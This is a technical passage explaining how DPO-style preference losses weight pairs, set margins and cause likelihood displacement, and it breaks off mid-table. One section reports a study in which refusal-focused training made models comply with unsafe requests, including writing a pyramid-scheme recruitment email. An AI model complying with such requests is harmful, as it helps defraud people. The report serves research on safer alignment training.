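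The logistic loss also gives some weight to pairs that the hinge loss ignores. Even with λ at twice β, the misranked pair keeps a weight of 0.27. Cho's conclusion that learning comes mainly from correctly ranked pairs therefore holds for a version of DPO with an enlarged reference term. Ordinary DPO supports the weaker conclusion that the loss does not prioritize pairs the model misranks.

### Raising the target for misranked pairs

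Two papers from 2026 examine the asymmetry through pairs with negative targets. Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026) call the problem "premature satisfaction" in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*. In their example, β is 1, the reference gap is −3 and the trained gap is −1. The weight has dropped to 0.119, although the model still gives the rejected response a higher probability.

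Yang and colleagues define an "undesirable solution space" of models whose gap is above the reference gap but still negative, and prove that the gradient weakens as such a model approaches the correct order. They also state that the gradient is small whenever the reference gap is strongly negative. This is false at the first step, when every weight is 0.5, but becomes true before the order changes. At β = 0.1, a pair that starts with a gap of about −47 nats (one standard deviation of their reference gaps below zero) has a weight of only 0.009 when its gap reaches zero.

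Starting from a better reference model helps only partly. Yuan and colleagues measured the reference gaps of three Llama-3-8B models on UltraFeedback's training pairs. Even for a model trained with SimPO, about 45 per cent of the gaps were negative.

HyPO replaces negative reference gaps with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. With β at 0.1, a pair with a reference gap of −10 has a weight of 0.73 instead of 0.5 at the start of training, while a pair with a gap of 10 stays at 0.5. Pairs that the reference model already ranks correctly by likelihood therefore keep the same initial weight but contribute a smaller share of the total. Yang and colleagues' E-CPOC loss is algebraically the same as the smoothed version of HyPO, although they derive it by adding a constraint to the original reinforcement-learning objective.

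In a direct comparison on UltraFeedback, 60.4 per cent of evaluation pairs were likelihood-correct after HyPO, against 55.9 per cent after DPO. An AI judge preferred HyPO's answers to DPO's in 55.9 per cent of comparisons. The larger gains on the main benchmarks come from a version of HyPO that also uses a stronger reference model and adds a constant to every target. Removing both additions lowered the score by an average of 4.2 points on AlpacaEval 2, a test in which an AI judge compares answers with those of a baseline model. Ordinary DPO scored 8.9 points below the full version, so replacing the negative gaps accounts for roughly half of the improvement.

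These results suggest that too little of DPO's update comes from misranked pairs. But HyPO also increases the total weight, and Yuan and colleagues found that raising every target by a constant helped too, so a stronger push overall may explain part of the gain. AMaPO and FocalPO change the weights of correctly ranked pairs directly, in opposite directions.

### SimPO's constant margin

SimPO, which scores responses by average log-probability and has no reference model, gives every pair the same target, γ. Its gradient weight is

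weight = σ(γ − reward margin)

SimPO's curve is DPO's curve shifted to the right by γ. Meng and colleagues recommend a γ between 0.5 and 1.5 and a β between 2 and 2.5.

| Reward margin | Weight at γ = 0 | Weight at γ = 0.5 | Weight at γ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.38 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.029 | 0.076 |
| 7 | 0.0009 | 0.0015 | 0.0041 |

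The shift raises every pair's weight, by the largest factor for pairs already ahead. With γ at 1.5, a pair at a margin of 7 pulls about 4.5 times as hard as it would without the shift, while a pair at −1 pulls only 1.26 times as hard. In the example with 900 pairs at a margin of 3 and 100 at −1, the easy pairs' share of the weight grows from 37 to 64 per cent.

SimPO keeps pushing to widen the chosen response's lead at any finite margin, although *The Alignment Paradox* describes the push as lasting until that lead reaches γ/β. With γ at 1.5 and β at 2, this target is 0.75 nats per token, or 150 nats in total for two responses of 200 tokens each. A pair exactly at the target still has a weight of 0.5, because a constant target shifts the weight curve without bringing it to zero. By contrast, a hinge loss stops pushing at its target, and IPO's squared loss pushes the lead back down once it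 exceeds its target.

The extra pull on correctly ranked pairs does not necessarily make the model worse. When Meng and colleagues set γ to zero, the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 fell from 21.5 to 16.8 per cent for a model built on the Mistral 7B base model, and from 32.1 to 30.9 per cent for one built on the instruction-tuned version. A positive γ also strengthens the pull of misranked pairs, so this comparison cannot isolate the effect of correctly ranked ones. As they increased γ, reward accuracy on unseen pairs kept rising, but the win rate eventually fell and the chosen responses became less likely.

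## Why the loss sets no finite target for a separated pair

DPO's gradient weight shrinks as a pair's margin grows but never reaches zero, so widening any finite margin still lowers the loss. This happens because most datasets have only one preference label per pair, and DPO fits that label as if every possible rater would agree with it.

### One verdict as certainty

Suppose that a share a of raters prefers the chosen response and that the training data contains all their votes. With m for the reward margin, the average loss on the pair is

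loss = −a log σ(m) − (1 − a) log σ(−m)

The derivative of the loss with respect to the margin m is σ(m) − a, so the loss is lowest when m = log(a / (1 − a)). Dividing this margin by β gives the ideal widening of the log-probability gap, as in the formula Chen, Malladi and colleagues derived.

| Share preferring the chosen response | Ideal reward margin | Ideal widening of the gap at β = 0.1 | Ideal widening at β = 0.5 |
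|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 1.4 | 14 nats | 2.8 nats |
| 0.9 | 2.2 | 22 nats | 4.4 nats |
| 0.99 | 4.6 | 46 nats | 9.2 nats |
| 1 | infinite | infinite | infinite |

At β = 0.1, if 90 per cent of raters agree, the loss is lowest when the probability ratio has been multiplied by about 3.5 billion. That change is large but finite, and training past it raises the loss. When a is 1, the derivative is σ(m) − 1, which is negative at every margin. A pair with a single rater always falls in this last row, because one rater out of one preferred the chosen response.

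The infinite target therefore comes from sparse labels combined with a model flexible enough to fit each pair separately. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) proves that with unlimited comparisons, the same loss recovers the true preference rates whenever a Bradley-Terry model can represent them. If a model cannot tell two pairs apart and their labels conflict, the best margin is finite, because no margin satisfies both labels. Such conflicts are probably common, since *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) cites estimates that over 25 per cent of the labels in HH-RLHF are noisy. But a model with billions of parameters can learn to tell most pairs apart if it trains for long enough.

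### Why a larger β does not help

*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2023) shows that if raters always prefer one response to another, the reward difference must be infinite under the Bradley-Terry model. The optimal policy then gives the rejected response a probability of zero, whatever the regularisation strength β.

The penalty cannot prevent this because it is finite and the reward is infinite. If the reference model assigns two responses equal probability, moving all the probability to one of them gives a penalty of β × log 2, which is 0.07 at β = 0.1 and 69 at β = 100.

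Real preferences are rarely unanimous, but a few votes can make them look unanimous, as with AlpacaFarm's four raters. In an example from Azar and colleagues, the true share of votes for the preferred response is 0.8, but the estimated share is 1. They call the result overfitting, and the ordinary definition fits the model's confidence. Suppose a model has a positive margin on many pairs of this kind and we score it on fresh votes. The average loss is 0.50 at the ideal margin of 1.4, 0.82 at a margin of 4 and 1.40 at a margin of 7, which is twice the loss of an untrained model. The model still predicts 80 per cent of the votes correctly at all three margins because its ordering of the responses has not changed.

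Azar and colleagues confirmed the prediction in a toy problem with three possible responses and no prompt. The data contained one comparison for each pair, all consistent with a single order. After 18,000 training steps, DPO put all the probability on the top response at every regularisation strength they tried. They suggest that classic reinforcement learning from human feedback partly avoids this because developers regularise the reward model, which keeps its rewards finite.

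### Low loss without the chosen response

An infinite margin also doesn't determine which responses gain the probability that the rejected one loses. The loss depends only on the chosen response's probability relative to the rejected one's, so it can be low even when the model produces neither.

| | Prob. of chosen | Prob. of rejected | Prob. of everything else | Reward margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
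| Reference | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Model A | 0.6 | 10⁻²⁰ | 0.4 | 4.6 | 0.010 |
| Model B | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁵⁰ | almost 1 | 10.1 | 0.00004 |

A developer would clearly want Model A. Model B has the lower loss, although it produces the chosen response one time in a million.

Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) prove a general version of this result in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*. They assume that no response appears in more than one pair and that the model has a separate parameter for each response. Under these assumptions, a model minimises the DPO loss in the limit if and only if it gives every rejected response zero probability and every chosen response a probability above zero. It can therefore give nearly all of its probability to text that never appeared in the training data. Changing β alters how fast training approaches such a solution but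 not whether the solution is optimal.

Models like A that give the rejected response ever smaller probabilities approach the same minimum, so the theorem does not show that training ends at B. The starting point, the optimiser and the parameters that responses share influence which solution training approaches. Fisch and colleagues do give one case where training moves in the wrong direction, a bag-of-words model, which ignores word order. If all words start equally likely and the two responses have the same length, an upper bound on the chosen response's probability never rises during training. Probability shifts instead to strings that repeat the word most overrepresented in the chosen response.

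Their experiments with a real language model gave much less alarming results. On Anthropic's helpfulness data, an AI judge preferred the DPO model's answers to those of the fine-tuned model it started from in 64.2 per cent of comparisons. A model that had lost the ability to produce good answers would not win that often. The chosen response's probability sometimes falls in practice (likelihood displacement), but the fall can be far milder than in the limiting case.

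### How slowly margins grow

Statisticians have long known that logistic regression has no finite optimum when the training data is separable, meaning that some set of weights classifies every example correctly. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) shows how training behaves in that case, and the result makes the lack of a finite optimum seem less worrying.

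Their model computes each margin as a weighted sum of fixed features. For preference data, the features would be the differences between the chosen and rejected responses. They prove that under gradient descent the weights grow in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps. A single pair is enough to see why. If the margin rises at a rate equal to its gradient weight, then

dm/dt = 1 / (1 + e^m)

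and, starting from zero, the time needed to reach margin m is m + e^m − 1. Reaching a margin of 4 takes about 58 units of time and reaching 8 takes about 2,988. The second stretch, from 4 to 8, is therefore about 51 times as long as the first. (With an exponential loss, which has nearly the same tail, the factor is e⁴, or about 55.)

The weights also converge to the direction that makes the smallest margin in the data as large as possible for weights of a given size. This happens because the least-separated examples come to dominate the gradient, a pattern Xu and colleagues also prove for preference training. Late in such a run, easy pairs contribute almost nothing to the gradient, which is the opposite of what the overfitting explanation requires.

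*On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) explains that standard statistical bounds guarantee fewer errors on new data for classifiers with larger margins, so the drift towards a large-margin direction can help explain why models trained for a long time generalise. Nacson, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, show the same drift for a large family of losses, provided their tails fall quickly enough.

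Soudry and colleagues illustrate the point with an image classifier trained for 4,000 epochs. Between epochs 50 and 4,000, its loss on validation images more than doubled, from 0.52 to 1.18, while its error rate fell from 12.4 to 8.9 per cent. The loss rose because the model grew more confident in all its predictions, including the wrong ones. Most of the gain in accuracy came by epoch 2,000, when the classifier made no training errors. Over the next 2,000 epochs, the validation error fell only from 8.92 to 8.9 per cent. This is good evidence that continued training did no harm in this case, but it gives very little reason to think it helped.

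Validation loss in DPO can rise for the same reason. If the model orders even a few validation pairs differently from their labels, growing margins will eventually raise the average loss, even if the ordering has not become worse.

### What changes in a language model

The most important difference here between a classifier and a language model is how people use them. A classifier's decisions depend only on the direction of its weights, so doubling every weight leaves each example on the same side of the boundary. A language model generates text by sampling from its probabilities, so the size of a log-probability gap matters as well as its sign. Widening a gap from 40 to 80 nats leaves the order of two responses unchanged, but the parameter changes that widen it can alter the probabilities of many other responses, so the argument that growing confidence is harmless in a classifier does not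 carry over to language models.

The proof also assumes fixed features, but preference training changes the network that produces them. Soudry and colleagues can extend their theorem to a deep network if only one layer is being trained and its units have stopped switching on and off, but ordinary DPO meets neither condition.

In a small test by Soudry and colleagues, the optimiser Adam, on which AdamW is based, classified all the training data correctly but did not converge to the maximum-margin direction. Adam's steps also shrink less than the gradients do, so margins may grow much faster than the logarithm of training time. This makes the average margin of about 7 in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* less surprising.

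Most preference training also stops long before the limit these theorems describe. Im and Li therefore analyse short runs, in which the loss stays within a constant factor of its starting value. They use a simplified model with one-token answers and prompts that form two clusters. If the clusters are well separated and the dataset is large enough, the model orders almost no new pairs wrongly, even when many labels are flipped. Their result covers both DPO and losses with finite targets, so in this setting an infinite optimum does not by itself cause poor generalisation.

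### Losses with a finite target

*Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) places these methods in one family. Each applies a convex function f to the reward margin m, and the choice of f determines what happens to pairs the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin. DPO uses the logistic loss. SLiC (2023) uses a hinge loss, max(0, 1 − m), although the original version also includes a supervised-learning term. IPO, which Azar and colleagues proposed as their remedy, uses a squared loss.

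In the original notation, IPO's target is to widen the gap by 1/(2τ), where τ plays the role of β. At τ = 0.1 that is 5 nats, which multiplies the probability ratio by about 148. The target reward margin m is 0.5 for any τ, and the loss is (m − 0.5)² up to a constant factor.

A fourth option keeps the logistic loss but replaces the certain label with a probability p below 1. The push on the margin is then p − σ(m), which reaches zero at a margin of log(p / (1 − p)). The table compares the four pushes. Positive numbers widen the margin and negative ones narrow it.

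| Reward margin | DPO | Hinge (SLiC) | Squared (IPO) | Soft label, p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1 | 1 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.38 | 1 | 0 | 0.28 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0 | −3 | 0.02 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0 | −7 | −0.08 |

The hinge loss stops updating a pair once its margin passes 1. Unlike Cho's version, whose threshold for ordinary DPO coefficients is zero, it gives every pair a full-strength gradient at the start. IPO continues to update easy pairs. If updates from other pairs raise a pair's margin to 4, IPO's gradient lowers it with seven times the strength it first used to raise it. Easy pairs can therefore make up a large share of IPO's update too, but that share lowers their margins.

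IPO gives every pair the same target separation, and Fisch and colleagues show an odd side effect of this with responses ranked in a chain. Suppose the data contains two comparisons, in which C beats B and B beats A. IPO separates C from A by two units, one for each comparison. Adding a third comparison in which C beats A should strengthen the case for C, but it narrows the separation to 1.33 units because IPO gives this pair a target of one unit too.

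A finite target also doesn't determine where the probability goes. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) objects that IPO controls the ratio between two responses but not how far either one's probability moves from the reference. Azar and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that when the data omits some possible responses, infinitely many policies minimise their loss. These policies all have the right ratio between the responses in the data but differ in how much probability they leave for the rest. A model like B, but with a smaller gap, would still minimise the loss.

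### Whether a finite target helps in practice

Tang and colleagues tuned β separately for each loss and found similar trade-offs between performance and distance from the reference model across the losses. In their controlled experiments, performance with every loss rose and then fell as training continued. The tuned variants also performed about equally well on a summarisation task.

The shape of the losses near zero suggests why. As *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) explains, expanding any member of the family around a margin of zero gives one term that favours a wider margin and another that penalises its square. For DPO the expansion is

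loss ≈ 0.693 − m/2 + m²/8

which is lowest at a margin of 2. Early in training, DPO therefore behaves much like a squared loss with a finite target of 2. The absence of a real target matters only for pairs that get well beyond that range, and good tuning probably stops many runs before most pairs do.

IPO can even make a model worse. In *Margin Matching Preference Optimization*, Kim, Seo and colleagues (2024) trained a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model on UltraFeedback and scored it on MT-bench, where an AI judge rates answers from 1 to 10. The fine-tuned starting model scored 6.84. Training it with IPO lowered the score to 6.50, while DPO raised it to 7.40. One model is weak evidence, and IPO may have needed different settings, but bounding the margin was not enough to improve training in this test.

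Their own method uses soft labels. They set the target probability to σ(k × score gap), where the score gap is the difference between a judge's ratings of the two responses and k is a constant. The ideal reward margin is then exactly k × score gap. With k at 0.5, a pair whose ratings differ by 2 has a target margin of 1, and a pair whose ratings differ by 8 has a target of 4. Pairs that are easy for the judge still get the widest margins, but these have an end point. (Label smoothing in reward models rests on the same idea.)

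| MT-bench score, Gemma 7B | UltraFeedback (AI ratings) | Stanford Human Preferences (Reddit votes) |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 6.84 | 6.84 |
| DPO | 7.40 | 6.49 |
| Soft labels | 7.53 | 7.23 |

The soft labels made little difference on UltraFeedback. On the Reddit data, they improved the model, while DPO left it worse than before training. Kim, Seo and colleagues attribute the difference to noise in human preferences. This fits the theory, because treating a label as certain should do the most damage where the label is least reliable. But soft labels also carry information about the strength of each preference that DPO never receives, so the improvement cannot all be credited to finite targets.

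The results of Fisch and colleagues support the same conclusion. They trained models to match the finite reward differences of an explicit reward model. This method beat both DPO and IPO when they biased summarisation data so that shorter summaries won at least half of the comparisons. On helpfulness data with no added bias, their best variant won 49.7 per cent of direct comparisons with DPO and lost 46.9 per cent.

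### Extreme margins on tied pairs

If DPO learns too much certainty, the effect should be most visible on pairs where neither response is better. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, built such pairs from machine translations. For each Chinese sentence, they sampled 32 English translations from a 7-billion-parameter model and scored them with BLEURT, an automatic quality measure. They paired the best translation with the worst to make a clear pair, and used the two different translations with the closest scores as a tied pair.

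The researchers trained one model with DPO on clear pairs only and another on both kinds, then measured reward margins on pairs from a different test set. The table gives the means and standard deviations of these margins at β = 0.1.

| Training data | Margin on unseen clear pairs | Margin on unseen tied pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Clear pairs only | 8.2 ± 12.0 | 0.7 ± 13.2 |
| Clear and tied pairs | 2.4 ± 3.3 | 0.4 ± 4.8 |

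The average margin on tied pairs is close to zero, as it should be, but the spread is large. A margin of 13 means training has changed the log-probability gap by 130 nats for two translations of almost equal quality. The model trained on clear pairs gave most tied pairs a preference probability close to 0 or 1. Raising β to 1 reduced the spread only to 7.9.

This model had never trained on a tied pair, so its extreme margins on tied pairs came from training on the clear ones. When the training data included tied pairs, their margins hardly moved during the run (at β = 0.7), even though each had a winner and a loser like any other pair. Presumably the model couldn't find a pattern in the tiny score differences in the time available, and the conflicting updates largely cancelled. The target for each of those margins is still infinite in theory, but a short run made almost no progress towards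 it.

Extreme margins were not associated with poor translations, either. The best-scoring DPO models were trained on clear pairs alone, and adding tied pairs lowered quality at nearly every distance from the reference model. Chen, Yang and colleagues avoided this drop in quality with two modified losses that assign a probability to ties and pull the margins of tied pairs towards zero. At β = 0.1, these losses reduced the spread on unseen tied pairs to 1.3 and 2.0. The resulting models translated about as well as DPO models trained on clear pairs alone and stayed closer to the reference model.

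## Why the chosen response can lose probability while staying ahead

DPO's loss depends only on the chosen response's lead over the rejected one, so it can fall while both responses become less probable, as in this invented pair with β = 0.1.

| | Log-prob. of chosen | Log-prob. of rejected | Gap | Reward margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | −50 | −60 | 10 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Trained | −55 | −80 | 25 | 1.5 | 0.201 |

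The model ranks the pair correctly throughout, and the chosen response goes from 22,000 times as likely as the rejected one to 72 billion times as likely. But the model is now about 148 times less likely to produce the chosen response than before training. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. Other responses gain the lost probability, and they may be as good as the chosen one or much worse.

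### When an update lowers the chosen response

Write g_c and g_r for the gradients of the chosen and rejected log-probabilities. One step of gradient descent on the pair moves the parameters by C × (g_c − g_r), where C is the step size times β times the gradient weight. To a first approximation, each log-probability changes by the inner product of its own gradient with that step:

change in log π(chosen) ≈ C × (‖g_c‖² − g_c·g_r)

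change in log π(rejected) ≈ C × (g_c·g_r − ‖g_r‖²)

Subtracting the second line from the first gives C × ‖g_c − g_r‖², which is never negative, so the gap always widens. The chosen response nevertheless loses probability whenever

g_c·g_r > ‖g_c‖²

Yuan, Zeng and colleagues derive this condition in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (2024). They use the term "gradient entanglement" for the way each response's change depends on the other's gradient. The inner product of the two gradients is the product of their lengths and the cosine of the angle between them, so the condition requires the gradients to point in similar directions and the rejected gradient to be longer than the chosen one.

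| Length of g_c | Length of g_r | Cosine | Change in chosen | Change in rejected | Change in gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.3 | +0.4 C | −3.4 C | +3.8 C |
| 1 | 2 | 0.8 | −0.6 C | −2.4 C | +1.8 C |
| 2 | 1 | 0.8 | +2.4 C | +0.6 C | +1.8 C |

In the last row both responses gain probability, which is a problem if the purpose of the training is to suppress the rejected one.

### Why shared text makes this likely

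Yuan, Zeng and colleagues work out what one DPO step does at each position of the chosen response when the two responses differ in a single word in the middle. Before that word, the text and context are identical, so the gradients from the two responses cancel. The chosen response gains probability at the differing word, but it usually loses probability on the words after it, even though they are the same in both responses.

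Suppose a later word shared by both responses has probability 0.9 after the chosen beginning and 0.7 after the rejected one. DPO pushes the word up in the first context and down in the second, in proportion to one minus its probability, so the upward push is 0.1 and the downward push is 0.3. If the model handles the two contexts in nearly the same way, the larger downward push lowers the word's probability in both. If each position has only one alternative word and the differing words start out equally likely, 25 such shared words cancel the whole gain at the differing word.

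The calculation assumes that the model gives the shared words a higher probability after the chosen beginning than after the rejected one. Pal and colleagues made the same assumption in 2024 when they proposed DPO-Positive, a modified loss.

Yuan, Zeng and colleagues tested the prediction by training GPT-2 small to label the sentiment of tweets. When the responses were just "Positive." and "Negative.", the chosen response gained probability. When both continued with "sentiment", it lost probability, and it lost more when they continued with "sentiment based on my judgement". The gradients of the two responses also grew more alike as the shared ending grew longer. But the chosen response lost probability even though the inner product never exceeded ‖g_c‖² in these runs. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues suggest the first-order approximation was too loose. The condition therefore explains the direction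 of the effect better than it predicts exactly when the chosen response will lose probability.

Real preference data often contains similar responses. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, quote an UltraFeedback pair in which the chosen response is "Dan, the protagonist, got a coke out of the cooler." and the rejected one is "Dan got coke out of the cooler." In another, both responses are "Female." (A pair of truly identical responses does no harm, since its gradients cancel completely.)

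They also measured the gradients of a fine-tuned Llama 3 8B model on UltraFeedback's test pairs. The inner product was positive for 71.4 per cent of the pairs. For about 18 per cent of all pairs, it was at least ‖g_r‖², so the probabilities of both responses would rise. At most 53 per cent of pairs could therefore lower the probability of their own chosen response at the start of training.

### Displacement with one-word answers

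Razin and colleagues showed that displacement can occur even with short responses and few pairs. They used prompts that ask whether the model would make a certain statement, and fine-tuned three models to answer in one token. They then ran DPO for 100 steps on a single prompt and repeated this with up to ten prompts. The table gives the largest fall in the chosen token's probability between any two steps, averaged over runs.

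| Model | Chosen | Rejected | Probability of chosen | Tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes, and "No" after a space |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | yes, Yeah, no |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.03 | other spellings of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never, sure |

Razin and colleagues call displacement benign when the responses that gain probability are as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic when they are substantially worse. The third row shows the largest fall in the chosen response's probability, but the displacement is benign because the model still answers yes. Displacement was catastrophic when training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" made "Yes" more likely.

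That reversal can be temporary. In OLMo-1B, "Yes" had gained 0.40 after five steps, but after 25 steps lower-case "no" had gained 0.90 and "Yes" was no longer among the three biggest gainers. Opposite answers were less common when the researchers skipped the initial fine-tuning.

The chosen response can lose probability while staying ahead because of how the model scores tokens. At each position, the network produces a hidden embedding, a list of numbers that summarises the text so far. A token's score, or logit, is the inner product of this embedding and the token's own vector, called its unembedding. DPO moves the hidden embedding in the direction of the chosen token's unembedding minus the rejected token's, so logits rise most for the tokens whose unembeddings align most with that difference.

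Suppose the vectors are (2, 0) for "No", (2, 2) for "Never" and (−2, −1) for "Yes". The difference between "No" and "Never" is (0, −2), because the part they share cancels. Moving the hidden embedding by that amount changes the logit of "No" by 0, "Never" by −4 and "Yes" by +2. The logit of "No" rises relative to "Never", as the loss requires, but the logit of "Yes" rises relative to both.

The effect depends on the hidden embedding being trainable. Razin and colleagues prove that if the embedding stays fixed and the responses are single tokens, the chosen response never loses probability. Squeezing, the concentration of probability on the model's most likely output, still occurs in that setting, so they conclude that it cannot by itself explain why the chosen response loses probability.

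### A similarity score for pairs

For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive a measure called the centred hidden embedding similarity, or CHES. Add up the hidden embeddings at every position of the chosen response to get H_c, and do the same for the rejected response to get H_r. Then

CHES = H_c·H_r − ‖H_c‖²

This score has the same form as the condition on the gradients, with summed embeddings in place of gradients. A higher score predicts a larger fall in the chosen response's probability. The score takes much less compute than the gradients because it needs only one pass of the data through the model. The exact expression multiplies each pair of embeddings by a coefficient between −2 and 2. The score sets all these coefficients to 1 because over 69 per cent of them were positive on average.

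The simplification worked well in tests. Razin and colleagues scored pairs from UltraFeedback and AlpacaFarm, took groups of 512 pairs at five points from the lowest scores to the highest, and trained a separate model on each group. On UltraFeedback, the chosen responses' log-probabilities always fell more in groups with higher scores, and they rose in the lowest-scoring groups. Pal and colleagues had linked displacement to small edit distances in controlled examples, but edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one text into the other, did not predict displacement on this more varied data.

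Pairs with high scores often had a longer rejected response. Embeddings from current models nearly all point in broadly similar directions, so a longer rejected response adds more positive terms to H_c·H_r.

### Training that made models refuse less

The most worrying result comes from Razin and colleagues, who tried to make Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct refuse more unsafe requests, though both models already refused most of them. They sampled two answers from each model to prompts from SORRY-Bench, a collection of unsafe requests. A judge model marked each answer as a refusal or not, and refusals became the chosen responses. If both answers were refusals, or neither was, a reward model picked the better one.

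On the training prompts, DPO reduced Gemma's refusal rate from 80.5 to 54.8 per cent and Llama's from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent, and the rates fell by similar amounts on held-out prompts. For over 70 per cent of the prompts, both answers were refusals, like "No" and "Never". Training the model to prefer one refusal over the other moved probability to answers that complied. For example, one prompt asked for an email recruiting retired women into a pyramid scheme. Llama refused it twice before training and wrote the email afterwards.

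The researchers then tried three remedies. They added a supervised term to the loss, which directly raises the chosen response's probability. They replaced the data with "gold" pairs, each containing one answer that people had labelled as a refusal and one they had labelled as compliance, drawn from a varied set of models. Finally, they kept only the 5 per cent of the original pairs with the lowest CHES scores, after adjusting for length.

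| Training | Change in chosen log-prob., Gemma | Change in chosen log-prob., Llama | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −59.2 | −48.1 | fell sharply |
| DPO with supervised term | +20.2 | +28.6 | did not fall |
| DPO on gold pairs | +54.6 | +24.9 | did not fall |
| DPO on filtered pairs | −45.7 | −27.7 | rose more than with the supervised term |

Filtering improved refusals more than the supervised term did, even though the chosen responses still lost a lot of probability. With filtering, that probability presumably went to other refusals, so the size of the drop doesn't reliably indicate how much harm it does.

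Filtering also cut the training set to roughly 18 pairs, so those models trained much less. Shorter training could explain why refusals did not collapse, but not why they increased. Keeping up to 15 per cent of the pairs gave similar results, but refusal rates dropped again when more were kept.

### When displacement does no harm

DPO has improved many models' general instruction following, which suggests that displacement is often benign there. An open question usually has many good answers, so the model can move away from the one in the dataset and still answer well. Razin and colleagues do not claim that displacement is always harmful, but they argue that almost any displacement is catastrophic for mathematics problems because these have few correct answers. This could explain lost mathematical ability without involving overfitting.

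A large fall can also come from a small part of the response. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) traces displacement to the lack of normalisation in the implicit reward and finds that the displacement is concentrated on outlier tokens. In a response of 200 tokens, a fall of 5 nats could mean that every token became 2.5 per cent less likely. It could also mean that a single token's probability fell from 0.5 to 0.003, in which case the model might have changed only one word.

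### What this means for pairs already in the right order

The chosen response can lose probability even when the model already ranks the pair correctly. The reward margin enters the one-step equations only through C, which is always positive, so a large margin makes the pair's own effect on the chosen response smaller but cannot change its direction. Training on other pairs can also lower the chosen response's probability. Razin and colleagues note that in their experiments the chosen response often lost probability while remaining more probable than the rejected one.

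Likelihood-correct pairs may be more prone to displacement. Displacement requires the rejected response's gradient to be longer than the chosen one's, and less predictable text tends to produce longer gradients. If two responses have equal length and the model already finds the rejected one less likely, the rejected one probably has the longer gradient. Long rejected responses also tend to have both low total log-probabilities and high CHES scores. Nobody seems to have measured how strong this connection is, and it doesn't show whether the displacement is harmful.

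Ease for a judge is a different matter, because a pair can be easy to judge whether or not its responses are similar.

| | Similar responses | Dissimilar responses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy for a judge | A correct solution and a copy with one wrong digit | A refusal and a harmful answer |
| Hard for a judge | Two polite refusals | Two good essays with different arguments |

In the refusal experiment, pairs with one refusal and one compliant answer tended to have lower CHES scores than pairs of two refusals or two compliant answers. Filtering by CHES score therefore favoured pairs that were easy to judge and removed many near-ties. If easy pairs had caused the damage, filtering should have made it worse.

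Researchers disagree about whether to discard the similar pairs. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) argues that they may still carry useful information, even if a margin-based loss is the wrong way to extract it. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) keeps difficult pairs, introduces them through a curriculum, and reports better results on UltraFeedback than with DPO-Positive or an added supervised term.

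### Giving the chosen response more weight

Three remedies change the balance between the two gradients. If a loss multiplies the chosen gradient by k times as much as the rejected one, the chosen response falls only when

g_c·g_r > k × ‖g_c‖²

In the earlier example with lengths 1 and 2 and a cosine of 0.8, any k above 1.6 raises the chosen response's probability. But the rejected response's probability falls only if k is below 2.5, so a weight above 2.5 raises both.

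DPO-Positive adds weight only when the chosen response has dropped below its reference probability. It replaces the reward margin in the loss with

reward margin − λ × max(0, log π_ref(chosen) − log π(chosen))

For the pair at the start of this section, the log-probability of the chosen response has fallen by 5 nats. With λ at 0.5, the penalty is 2.5, which turns the margin of 1.5 into −1.0 and raises the loss from 0.201 to 1.313. The ratio k becomes (β + λ)/β, or 6. Once the chosen response recovers its reference probability, the penalty is zero and the loss is the ordinary DPO loss again.

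The supervised term, often called an NLL (negative log-likelihood) term, subtracts α × log π(chosen) from the loss. Its weight in the gradient does not depend on the reward margin. Let k be the weight on raising the chosen response's log probability divided by the weight on lowering the rejected one's. With α at 0.05 and β at 0.1, k is 2 at a margin of zero and about 29 at a margin of 4, so training on well-separated pairs becomes close to supervised fine-tuning on the chosen response. The term protects the chosen response's probability, but it also means that easy pairs keep influencing the model as their margins grow.

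Yuan, Zeng and colleagues trained Mistral 7B on TL;DR, a dataset of summaries of Reddit posts. Ordinary DPO lowered the log-probabilities of both the chosen and rejected responses on the evaluation set, while DPO-Positive and three losses with supervised terms consistently raised the log-probability of the chosen response.

DPO-Shift instead weakens the push on the rejected response by multiplying its implicit reward by a factor f below 1, which makes k equal to 1/f. Yang, Jiang and colleagues prove that, when the gradients overlap, one DPO-Shift step leaves the chosen response more probable than a DPO step would, though usually with a smaller reward margin. They trained two models on UltraFeedback and scored them on MT-Bench.

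| Factor f | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 5.64 | 5.88 |
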